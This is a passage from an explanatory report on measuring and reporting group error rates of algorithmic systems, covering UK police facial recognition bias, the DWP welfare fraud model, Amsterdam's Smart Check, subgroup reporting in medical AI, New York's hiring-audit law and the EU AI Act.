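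The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. But the Home Office has said that the police setting returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. The laboratory measured 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and 97.4% at 0.85, which suggests that the police use a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. At such thresholds, about 10% or more of the test searches for Black women produced false positives.

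Rates in actual use could be much higher, because the police database is about 100 times larger than the test database and gives the algorithm far more chances to find a lookalike. The gap between groups could be wider or narrower, depending on how many people from each group the database contains.

### The government's reply and the position in late 2026

The Home Office said the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances". It added that people check every potential match, that police had reissued their training and guidance, and that it would test the Idemia algorithm in operation in early 2026. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that Cognitec's software has improved since the 2020 version that the police use.

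The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, first heard about the bias the week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), in which it said it was disappointing not to have been told sooner. In March 2026 it was still discussing the matter with the Home Office, and in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) it urged all forces to test routinely for bias. On 4 November, the Home Office promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

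A week later, the inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's account. Officers had uploaded images that were blurred or contained several faces. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on matches. These findings weaken the Home Office's main defence, since human checks protect innocent people only if officers carry them out. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches to the police chiefs' council, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

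## Monitoring in live use: welfare fraud models in Britain and Amsterdam

The police tests used volunteers, and most of the clinical audits used old records. Once a model is in daily use, its operator can measure how the model and the staff together treat real applicants. But the operator learns the outcome only for people its staff investigate. If a welfare agency pays a claim without checking it, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent.

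Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to estimate the probability that a request for an advance of Universal Credit is fraudulent. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age, and an advance is a repayable sum that covers a new claimant's costs until the first payment. A member of staff reviews each request that the model classes as high risk, then approves or refuses it. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model scores almost a million requests a year.

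### The 2024 analysis

In February 2024, DWP compared the model's results across groups in an 11-page internal analysis, which it later released to the Public Law Project, a legal charity. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, DWP found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic it examined: age, disability, marital status and nationality. The disparities appeared both in whom the model referred and in what staff then decided. DWP still had no "immediate concerns" about unfair treatment, because a human makes every decision. It had not analysed race, sex or religion, but had no immediate concerns there either, because the same safeguards applied to everyone.

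DWP blacked out the details, saying that they could help people game the system. Readers therefore learned that the gaps were unlikely to be due to chance, but not how large they were or whom they affected. In a sample this big, even a small gap can be statistically significant. Suppose a model refers 1% of one group and 1.06% of another, with 250,000 people in each. The ratio of the rates is 1.06 (95% confidence interval 1.004 to 1.12), so the difference is significant even though it amounts to only 6 extra referrals per 10,000 people.

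The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* records that DWP then promised to publish its analysis of bias.

### The assessment for 2024–25

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) is a fairness assessment, with a statistical annex, of requests scored between April 2024 and March 2025. When a claimant had made several requests, DWP chose one at random, which avoids counting repeated records as independent.

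For each group, DWP calculated the share of scored requests that the model referred as high risk, and the share of those referred requests that staff refused. The second share is the model's PPV if every refusal was a case of fraud. DWP then divided each group's rates by those of a comparison group, which was the largest group each time.

DWP applied two tests to these ratios. It called a ratio statistically significant if its 95% confidence interval excluded 1, and "notable" if the ratio was below 0.80 or above 1.25. The second test is a tolerance margin based on the four-fifths rule from American employment law, and it is a sensible way to avoid flagging trivial gaps. For example, the model was 1.13 times as likely to refer people aged 25 to 34 as people aged 35 to 44, which DWP labelled significant but not notable.

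The table gives the published ratios, followed by two columns of estimates that are not in the annex.

| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | PPV ratio | Wrongful referrals if comparison PPV is 20% | Wrongful referrals if comparison PPV is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Aged 25–34 | 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Aged 45–54 | 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
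| Aged 55–65 | 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Aged 66 or over | 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 59 | 87 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Reported an illness | Did not | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

All the published ratios are statistically significant except the PPV ratio of 0.97 for non-UK nationals.

The estimates show how often the model referred a request that staff then approved, relative to the comparison group. If R is the referral ratio, C the PPV ratio and q the comparison group's PPV, the ratio of wrongful referrals per request is:

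R × (1 − C × q)/(1 − q)

DWP does not publish q, so the table uses two assumed values. For some groups, the ratio of wrongful referrals barely depends on q. When C is below 1, this ratio must be at least R. People aged 55 to 65 were therefore at least 2.8 times as likely as people aged 35 to 44 to make a request that staff approved only after the model had flagged it.

### Missing counts and missing groups

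The annex labels results as significant or not, but omits the confidence limits and group sizes. These omissions matter most for results close to a boundary. DWP calls the PPV ratio of 1.22 for people aged 25 to 34 not notable, but the interval might extend past the 1.25 boundary. DWP also describes the PPVs of UK and non-UK nationals as equivalent solely because the ratio of 0.97 is not significant. That description is probably fair, however. Staff refused about 2,300 flagged requests a year. If 700 of those came from non-UK nationals, and about 30% of referrals in both groups ended in refusal, the interval would be roughly 0.90 to 1.04.

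DWP does say that claimants aged 66 or over made up 0.1% of the observations, so there were probably 1,000 of them at most. Most people of that age cannot claim Universal Credit, and these had qualified through a younger partner or moved over from an older benefit. DWP warns readers to treat the results with caution because the sample is small, but a small sample cannot explain a ratio of 49. If the group had 900 people and the model referred only 50 of them, the interval would still run from about 37 to 66, with 250,000 people aged 35 to 44 for comparison. The PPV ratio of 0.23 is much less certain, because it depends on the few older claimants whose requests staff refused.

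Age was the only characteristic protected by British equality law that DWP could test. Claimants can answer optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity and religion, but DWP analyses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant group responded. Too few of the claimants referred by the model did so. The assessment therefore does not cover race, sex or combinations of protected characteristics.

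DWP's 70% rule limits the uncertainty caused by missing answers. Suppose 60% of referred claimants answered, and 10% of those were Black. The true share among all referred claimants could be anywhere from 6%, if none of those who didn't answer were Black, to 46%, if all of them were. With 70% answering, the range is still 7% to 37%, so passing the threshold does not make the data reliable. DWP could learn more by following up a random sample of referred and unreferred claimants until nearly all of them had answered. Without something like this, the model will remain potentially "untestable for discrimination", as Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee.

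DWP partly filled the gap with data on nationality, couple status and reported illness, but it now insists these cannot stand in for any protected characteristic. Big Brother Watch says DWP had used them in internal documents as proxies for ethnicity, marital status and disability. If DWP's newer position is right, the earlier analysis covered fewer protected characteristics than its wording suggested.

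### From disparities to "minimal concerns"

Because fraud is not spread evenly across claims, DWP did not expect equal referral rates and instead checked whether its two ratios were consistent. If the model referred a group more often and those referrals were also right more often, DWP took this as a sign that the higher referral rate reflected more fraud in that group. It accepted the results for people under 35, couples and people who reported an illness, but rejected those for people over 44, whom the model referred more often although the referrals were right less often. DWP wrote that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect".

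The test is flawed because both ratios can point in the same direction while the model's mistakes fall mainly on one group. For example, the model referred couples 0.83 times as often as single claimants, and those referrals were right 0.24 times as often. DWP called this result good because both ratios are below 1. But the second ratio means that the model referred couples on much weaker grounds. If more than about 21% of single claimants' referrals were right, the model wrongly referred couples more often than single claimants, even though it referred couples less often overall.

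The result for non-UK nationals raises the same issue as the COMPAS dispute. Referrals were about as likely to be correct for them as for UK nationals, which is the kind of parity COMPAS's developer relied on. But the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so it also referred them wrongly about 2.3 times as often. DWP listed nationality, along with age, as a disparity that retraining should reduce, and did not cite the similar PPVs as a defence.

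DWP also argued that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a high referral rate for a recorded group does not mean that its real members commit more fraud. This is a fair point about the requests that staff refused. It does not explain a high referral rate among the requests they approved, since most of those presumably came from real members of the group.

Despite these findings, DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model while retraining it. Its other reasons were that staff make every decision, that the model is about three times as good at finding fraud as a random check, and that the median delay was one day for referred claimants whom staff then approved.

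The delay is the strongest of these because it measures the harm directly. A wrongful referral that delays someone by a day is much less serious than a wrongful arrest. But a median doesn't show the longest waits, DWP gives no figures by group, and the calculation leaves out legitimate claimants whom staff refused, since they count as correct referrals. They can apply again, and a successful second request would be evidence that the first refusal was wrong, but an analysis that keeps one random request per person will usually miss it.

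### What the control group can estimate

DWP also sends staff a random sample of requests that the model classed as low risk. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a record published in December 2025 under the government's transparency standard, explains that staff don't see the risk rating or whether the referral came from the model. This makes it harder for them to refuse a request just because the model flagged it. But if nearly all referrals are high risk, staff may still assume that any request they receive is too.

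The control group has a second use, which is to estimate how much fraud the model misses. Suppose it scores 100,000 requests and flags 1,000, of which staff refuse 200. They also review 1,000 of the 99,000 low-risk requests and refuse 10. The calculation takes three steps:

1. The refusal rate among low-risk requests is 10/1,000, or 1%.
2. Applied to all 99,000, this gives about 990 missed cases.
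3. The false negative rate is 990/(990 + 200), or 83%.

The Wilson interval for 10 out of 1,000 is 0.54% to 1.83%, so the false negative rate could be from 73% to 90%. The 200 refusals alone would show only that a fifth of the flags were right.

Estimating the same rate for one group is much harder. A group that makes up 5% of claimants would supply about 50 of the control referrals. If staff refused none of them, the upper limit on the group's refusal rate would still be 7%, or about 350 missed cases among its 4,950 low-risk requests. If staff had also refused 10 of the group's flagged requests, its false negative rate could be anywhere from 0% to 97%. An agency that wants group error rates has to sample more heavily from small groups and weight the results to match the population.

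DWP says it uses the sample to monitor false negatives, but the annex gives no false negative rate for any group or for claimants as a whole. The only published result is that the model was 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as random checks. This figure is hard to interpret because DWP describes the comparison sample as low-risk and high-risk requests combined "in equal proportions". If half the sample were high-risk requests, its fraud rate would be at least half the high-risk rate, so the model could be at most twice as effective. DWP may mean that it sampled the same proportion of each category, which would make the sample representative, or it may have reweighted the results.

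### Since the assessment

DWP's most senior official wrote to the Public Accounts Committee that staff had refused about 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, which saved less than £5 million. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, points out that this is less than 0.2% of the advances paid each year, and that DWP did not say whether the savings exceeded the model's cost. These figures weaken the argument that the model's performance justifies its disparities, but they do not settle it, because a model can also deter fraud.

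DWP was due to publish details of the retraining in 2026. On 10 July, it sent the Public Accounts Committee a letter about an "effectiveness assessment". The committee released the letter on 3 September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). A fairness assessment for 2025–26, which would show whether retraining had narrowed the gaps for older claimants and non-UK nationals, does not appear to be public. Computer Weekly reported in its account of the 2024 analysis that DWP intended to assess fairness every quarter.

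The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its own inquiry in August. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it says it received assurance from classified information that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model", and it concludes that EU citizens with protected rights were at no increased risk of disadvantage. The conclusion does not follow from that assurance. A model that does not use nationality can still refer non-UK nationals more often if they differ from other claimants in the data it does use, and DWP's own figures show that this model referred them 2.27 times as often. Those figures do not separate EU citizens from other foreign nationals, so they cannot show whether EU citizens in particular were worse off.

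In October, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no rates and said that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That statement can be true of the advances model only if a review before payment does not count as a fraud investigation.

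DWP is testing another model, which would choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). DWP again says that staff will make all the decisions. If it also reviewed some randomly chosen claims from the start, with enough from each group, it could measure the model's error rates by group before relying on the model.

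### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam abandoned a similar project, Smart Check, after a trial on live applications. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described it in a joint investigation in 2025. The model scored welfare applications to help staff decide which to investigate. The city wanted wrongful investigations to fall evenly across groups, so it compared how often the model wrongly flagged people in each group.

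The first version of Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers then reweighted the training data, which means they changed how much each past case counted in fitting the model. For example, giving more weight to past cases in which a foreign applicant had done nothing wrong makes the model less likely to treat features common among such applicants as warning signs. Reweighting reduced the gap in tests, but in the live pilot in 2023 the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others.

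How strongly a pilot supports the claim that the reweighting reversed the bias depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged in each group. Suppose a pilot included 100 honest Dutch applicants and 100 other honest applicants, and the model flagged 20 of the Dutch applicants and 12 of the others. The gap is 8 percentage points, but Newcombe's interval for it runs from −2 to 18. Because that range includes zero, the pilot would not show that the model was biased against Dutch applicants.

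The evidence that the gap had changed could be stronger. If an equally small test of the first version had found a gap of 8 points in the other direction, the change would be 16 points, with an interval of about 1.5 to 30. The data would then show that the gap had changed, but not that it had reversed direction. Even a real change might not be due to the reweighting, because the people who apply during a pilot may differ from those in the training data. And if the city checked several characteristics, a gap for one of them, such as sex, could easily arise by chance.

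Amsterdam did not need to prove a reversal to justify stopping, because the model also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. It therefore offered little benefit to weigh against the risk of treating some applicants unfairly. The city required evidence that the model should be used, whereas DWP left critics to prove that its own model should not be. DWP kept using that model despite large and statistically significant gaps because it judged the harm to be small.

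Whether a gap is statistically significant depends on the sample size as well as the size of the gap. In the hypothetical pilot, the city would need about 325 honest applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 20% and 12%. If it ran a smaller pilot and waited for significance, it could fail to notice that its model wrongly flagged one group nearly twice as often as another. With 250,000 people in each group, as in the earlier British example, even a difference between 1% and 1.06% is significant, so an agency that acted on every significant gap would keep retraining a national model over very small differences.

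## Surveys of what is reported, and what guidelines and laws require

DWP published ratios for its groups, but not the counts or confidence limits. Makers of medical AI usually publish even less. Surveys of regulatory documents and journal articles find few results by group and very few confidence intervals, although the main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models recommends reporting both.

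### AI devices cleared in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence for each medical device it clears. Nearly all AI devices go through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without new clinical tests.

Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the summaries of 692 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023. Only 25 summaries (3.6%) reported the race or ethnicity of the people tested or the intended users. Another gap was sample size, which 435 summaries (63%) omitted, so readers could not calculate a confidence interval even for the overall results.

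Other researchers sometimes cite this survey for more than it measured. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* cites it as finding that fewer than 19% of devices "report on age subgroups". But Muralidharan and colleagues counted summaries that stated people's ages, whether or not they reported how well the device works at each age. The survey also gives the figure as 18.4% in the abstract but 19.4% in the text.

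*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023 had a summary with separate results for at least one kind of group. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered 903 devices listed up to August 2024, and clinical studies were reported for 505 of them. Its category "information on sex subgroups" may include studies that gave only the number of men and women. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covered only the 168 devices authorised in 2024.

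| Survey | Devices | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muralidharan and colleagues | 692 | Race or ethnicity of people tested or intended users | 3.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | Results by any group | 8.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | Results by sex | 7.1% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | Results by age | 5.4% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | Results by race or ethnicity | 2.5% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 505 with a clinical study | Information on sex subgroups | 28.7% |
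| Windecker and colleagues | 505 with a clinical study | Information on age subgroups | 23.2% |
| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* | 168 | Sex of people tested | 43.5% |
| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* | 168 | Race or ethnicity of people tested | 15.5% |

Reporting has probably improved. Lin and colleagues found results by group for 11 of the 437 devices in their earlier period (2.5%) and for 49 of the 254 cleared from 2021 onwards (19.3%). The difference between Windecker's figures and Lin's is weaker evidence of improvement, because Windecker and colleagues left out devices with no clinical study and used a looser definition. As a share of all 903 devices, Windecker's figures are 16% for sex and 13% for age.

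A survey of public documents can't show which tests a company ran. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a summary may omit results that the FDA received. Their 8.7% is therefore a minimum for the share of companies that tested by group, and the rise since 2021 could reflect more testing, fuller publication or both. A missing result also doesn't show that a device works badly for anyone, but a hospital choosing between two products can use only the results it can see.

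Japan's public documents contain even less. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the approved products it examined. Three products (15%) did have results by make of scanner, so their companies could evidently break down results when they thought the difference mattered. One of the three, which detects lung nodules, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE machines and 69% on Canon machines.

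### Results by group in journal articles

A device's public summary may be brief because the detailed results are in a journal. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies that tested commercial radiology products on patients. Of these, 392 reported the number of patients by sex, age or race, but only 83 reported results for any such group. Six of those 83 omitted the group sizes, leaving 77 studies (14% of the total) that reported both. Only eight reported both for race or ethnicity.

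Walston and colleagues found no evidence that newer studies are more likely to report group results. The odds of reporting them rose by 3.9% with each year of publication, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 4.1% to a rise of 12.7%. Over ten years, the odds would fall by a third at the lower limit and more than triple at the upper limit, so the trend is unknown. They also found no difference for studies sponsored by the manufacturer, but the odds ratio of 1.01 has an interval of 0.49 to 1.92, so that relationship is unknown too.

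Walston and colleagues also calculated how many patients a comparison by sex would need, using tuberculosis software as the example. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes 139 people with tuberculosis of each sex. If 10% of those tested have the disease, a study needs about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. One study with that prevalence had 1,232 patients in total. In another, 0.2% of the 3,047 patients had tuberculosis, so it would have needed about 85,000 people of each sex. They concluded that 14 of the 21 datasets may be too small.

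Reviews of clinical prediction models show a similar lack of results by group. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined 45 widely cited papers, 23 on heart disease from 2013 to 2023 and 22 on COVID-19 from 2021 to 2023. None used a fairness metric, which is designed to measure how unequally a model treats groups. But the review also says that comparing AUROC by sex or race was "somewhat common", so some papers may still have reported results by group. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* used a broader criterion and found that 8 of 121 studies either reported performance by race, sex or socioeconomic status or tried to reduce bias.

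Some papers don't even give the overall error rates. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 studies of models that predict how ill a COVID-19 patient will become. The studies gave no sensitivity on data from outside the development sample for 39 of their 71 models, so readers could not know what share of severe cases those models missed. No study fully reported how the sample size was chosen.

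### Confidence intervals in medical imaging

MICCAI is one of the main conferences on medical image analysis. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) read all 221 of its 2023 papers on segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or tumour in an image. More than half (54.8%) gave no measure of variability for their results, and only one gave a confidence interval. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) adds the conference's papers on classification models, the kind most of the clinical audits examined. Over half of these papers also gave no measure of uncertainty, and only 12% of the rest gave confidence intervals, or fewer than 6% of all the classification papers.

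About half of the papers that reported variability gave a standard deviation, which describes how much the score varies between images. Readers have to divide it by the square root of the number of images to learn how precise the average is. If the standard deviation is 0.10, the 95% interval for the average is about ±0.02 with 100 images and ±0.04 with 25.

Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the missing confidence intervals for the average scores in the 77 papers that gave enough information. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one. They used data from an earlier competition to derive a formula for estimating the standard deviation from the average score, then checked it on 56 other competitions. The typical interval was 0.03 wide, but the typical lead of the best method over the second best was only 0.01. In 65% of the papers,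 the second-best method's average score was inside the best method's interval.

Those leads may not be due to chance, because both methods usually run on the same images, and a direct comparison image by image can detect a smaller difference than two separate intervals suggest. Christodoulou and colleagues say they were instead asking whether readers can trust each average. Even so, 83% of the segmentation papers claimed to beat the previous best method. Researchers who leave out the interval for the whole test set are unlikely to report one for a group that supplies a tenth of the images.

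### Sixty-three ways to measure fairness

Choosing a measure is another obstacle. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, searched the literature from 2014 to 2024 and found 63 fairness metrics in 42 papers. Researchers had developed only 19 specifically for health care. Just one measured clinical usefulness, and 33 depended on a decision threshold, which the evaluator may have chosen arbitrarily.

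The review advises against comparing groups by overall accuracy or equalised odds, because each combines both kinds of error into one figure. According to the review, comparing sensitivity and the false positive rate is useful if researchers report both. It recommends AUROC and calibration plots for each group, but advises against newer AUROC variants such as xAUC until researchers have tested them properly in medicine.

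Matos and colleagues found that fairness metrics rarely come with confidence intervals, and that the sample size they need is "largely unaddressed". They did not count how often researchers use each metric, so the review is better evidence about the available tools than about published audits. They also doubt that equality is always the right aim, and suggest asking whether the model meets a minimum acceptable standard for every group, like the required sensitivity of 85% in the earlier example.

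### What medical guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI, published in April 2024, is a checklist of what researchers should report when they develop or test clinical prediction models. It covers performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic ones. It also covers the justification for the study's size and anything the researchers did to make the model fairer. The checklist is very close to the proposal for group error rates with intervals, but it doesn't specify which groups to report, which measures to use or how many people each group needs.

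*A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* shows how researchers developing a model could estimate in advance how reliable its predictions will be for each group. In its breast cancer example, a planned sample of 920 women gives less reliable predictions for premenopausal women, who make up 26% of the data. Their predicted risks would typically be off by 0.032, compared with 0.027 for the other women. A researcher who sees this in advance can recruit more premenopausal women.

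Three other guidelines overlap with TRIPOD+AI. STARD-AI (2025), for studies of diagnostic accuracy, keeps the older STARD checklist's items on the precision of accuracy estimates and the reason for the sample size, and adds items on bias and fairness. Readers use PROBAST+AI (2025) to judge whether a study's design, including its sample size, is likely to have distorted the results. FUTURE-AI (2025) gives developers 30 recommendations, including identifying likely sources of bias, collecting data on personal attributes and testing for differences between groups.

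None of these is a law, and researchers often ignore such guidelines. Partheniadis and colleagues found that machine-learning studies of COVID-19 met 28% of the TRIPOD+AI requirements that applied to them. This comparison is partly unfair because nearly all the studies came out before the guideline. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* applied the same checklist to nine studies of software that reads breast cancer reports. One study fully covered the item on fairness, and six did not mention fairness.

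The FDA's position is stronger, but less clear than some papers suggest. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* states that the agency requires companies to give confidence intervals when they submit AI devices. Christodoulou and colleagues more accurately call these "recommendations". The January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that companies report both overall and relevant subgroup results, with a measure of uncertainty, and that the test data include enough people to support them. Even final guidance is not binding, so a company may satisfy the law in another way.

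One binding FDA regulation, for software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, requires a test set with enough cases from important subsets to estimate performance, with confidence intervals, in each. Its examples of subsets are patients with other diseases and images taken in different ways. It does not mention race, sex or age. A company could therefore meet this requirement with careful results for each type of scanner, like those in the Japanese documents.

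In *RISED* (2026), Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues point out that the reporting guidelines specify what a study must contain, but not how well a model must perform before a hospital uses it. Their free software supplies default performance limits and returns one of three verdicts (pass, fail or inconclusive), much as Huang and Hooker proposed for insurance. They also describe a 2024 US health department rule, HTI-1, that requires developers of decision-support software to show clinicians how the software performs for each subgroup.

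### Hiring tools and the four-fifths rule

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers employers that rely heavily on automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates the selection rate, the share of applicants whom the tool puts forward, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

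These are not error rates, because calculating an error rate requires knowing which applicants could do the job well, and an employer never learns this about the people it turns away. The law does not require confidence intervals or set a pass mark, but readers tend to compare the ratio with 0.80, the threshold in the four-fifths rule.

That rule comes from federal guidelines of 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages the group. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Matos and colleagues note that meeting the four-fifths rule is neither necessary nor sufficient under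 American disparate impact law.

The four-fifths rule is used well beyond hiring, as DWP's band of 0.80 to 1.25 shows. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes four models that predicted readmission after bowel cancer surgery in 112,077 patients. Error rates differed significantly between racial groups in every model. The models still counted as fair to Black patients compared with white patients under the four-fifths rule, which compares only how often a model makes a favourable prediction.

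### A ratio below four-fifths by chance

Suppose a hiring tool selects the same 30% of applicants from every group in the long run. An audit covers 1,000 applicants from one group, of whom the tool selected 300, and 20 from another. The smaller group's ratio is below 0.80 if the tool selected fewer than 24% of its members, which means 4 people or fewer. The table shows how often each result would occur.

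| Selected from the group of 20 | Small group's impact ratio | Large group's impact ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 0.67 or less | 1 | 24% |
| 5 to 7 | 0.83 to 1 | 0.86 to 1 | 53% |
| 8 or more | 1 | 0.75 or less | 23% |

In almost half of such audits, one group would appear to suffer adverse impact from a tool that treats both groups the same. The last row reflects the practice of comparing every group with the group that has the highest selection rate. If a few chance selections raise the rate for the group of 20, the group of 1,000 appears to be at a disadvantage.

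A confidence interval would have shown how uncertain the ratio is. With 4 people selected out of 20, the ratio is 0.67 and the Katz interval is roughly 0.28 to 1.61, so the data are consistent with both severe discrimination and none. With 200 people in the smaller group, the chance of its ratio falling below 0.80 drops to under 3%.

Because the group is small, the audit could also miss a real disparity. If the tool's true selection rate for the group were 15%, half the rate for everyone else, the audit would still give a ratio above 0.80 about one time in six. In those cases, an employer that published only the ratio would appear to have passed.

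### Leaving out groups below 2%

The city's rules let the auditor leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The group of 20 in the example is 1.96% of the 1,020 applicants, so the auditor could omit its ratio. The published summary must still give the reason for the omission and the group's number of applicants and selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio and its confidence interval themselves.

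This rule uses a group's share of the data, but the precision of a rate depends on the number of people in the group. In an audit of a million applicants, the auditor may omit a group of 19,000 because it is below 2%, although its selection rate would be accurate to within a percentage point. In an audit of 200 applicants, a group of 4 is exactly 2%, so the auditor has to publish a ratio that is almost meaningless. A better rule would require the ratio and its interval for every group, so that readers can tell from the interval's width which ratios to ignore.

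Merging small groups into "other" is the usual alternative to omitting them, and it can hide more. In the bowel cancer example, the models failed the four-fifths test only for patients of "Other" race. These patients were under 6% of the total, and the hospital may have recorded some of their races wrongly or not at all. The result did not show which patients needed attention. To get a usable estimate for each small group, auditors can instead borrow information from similar groups.

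### Who complies with the New York law

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about an automated tool. Like the surveys of medical devices, this search could not show what was done but not published. The law applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a published report may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't apply.

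The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Because the law leaves employers to judge whether they are covered, enforcing it requires active checks, but the city had mostly waited for complaints.

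### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers more of the systems in which group error rates matter, because its high-risk uses include hiring, access to public benefits and parts of policing. It also treats AI in many medical devices as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, its performance for the specific groups it will be used on. The technical file they keep for regulators must give accuracy for those groups as well as overall accuracy.

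The Act requires test data to be "sufficiently representative" and to have suitable statistical properties for the groups concerned, and it requires providers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination. But it does not mention confidence intervals or set a minimum number of people from each group. A provider could report a sensitivity of 90% for a group with 20 positives without telling the buyer that the Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97%. Technical standards could require the count and interval next to each figure.

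The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

### Privacy, missing data and cost

Results for very small groups can reveal facts about individuals. If a hospital reports that one Pacific Islander woman over 80 was readmitted and that its model missed her, her neighbours may be able to work out who she is. Deleting her row is not enough if the table also gives the total, because readers can subtract the other groups from it. Deleting a group's count but keeping its interval doesn't help either, because readers can calculate the count from the interval. For example, a Wilson interval of 17% to 69% can only come from 4 misses out of 10.

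Patient privacy is a good reason to limit what a hospital publishes about tiny groups, but not to skip the calculation. Medicare's rules forbid publishing counts of patients from 1 to 10, and a hospital could apply the same limit to its audit while giving the full figures to a regulator bound by confidentiality. It could also combine several years of data to increase the count without merging the group into another. The public table should still list the group and mark its result as withheld, so that readers don't assume the model has been shown to work for it.

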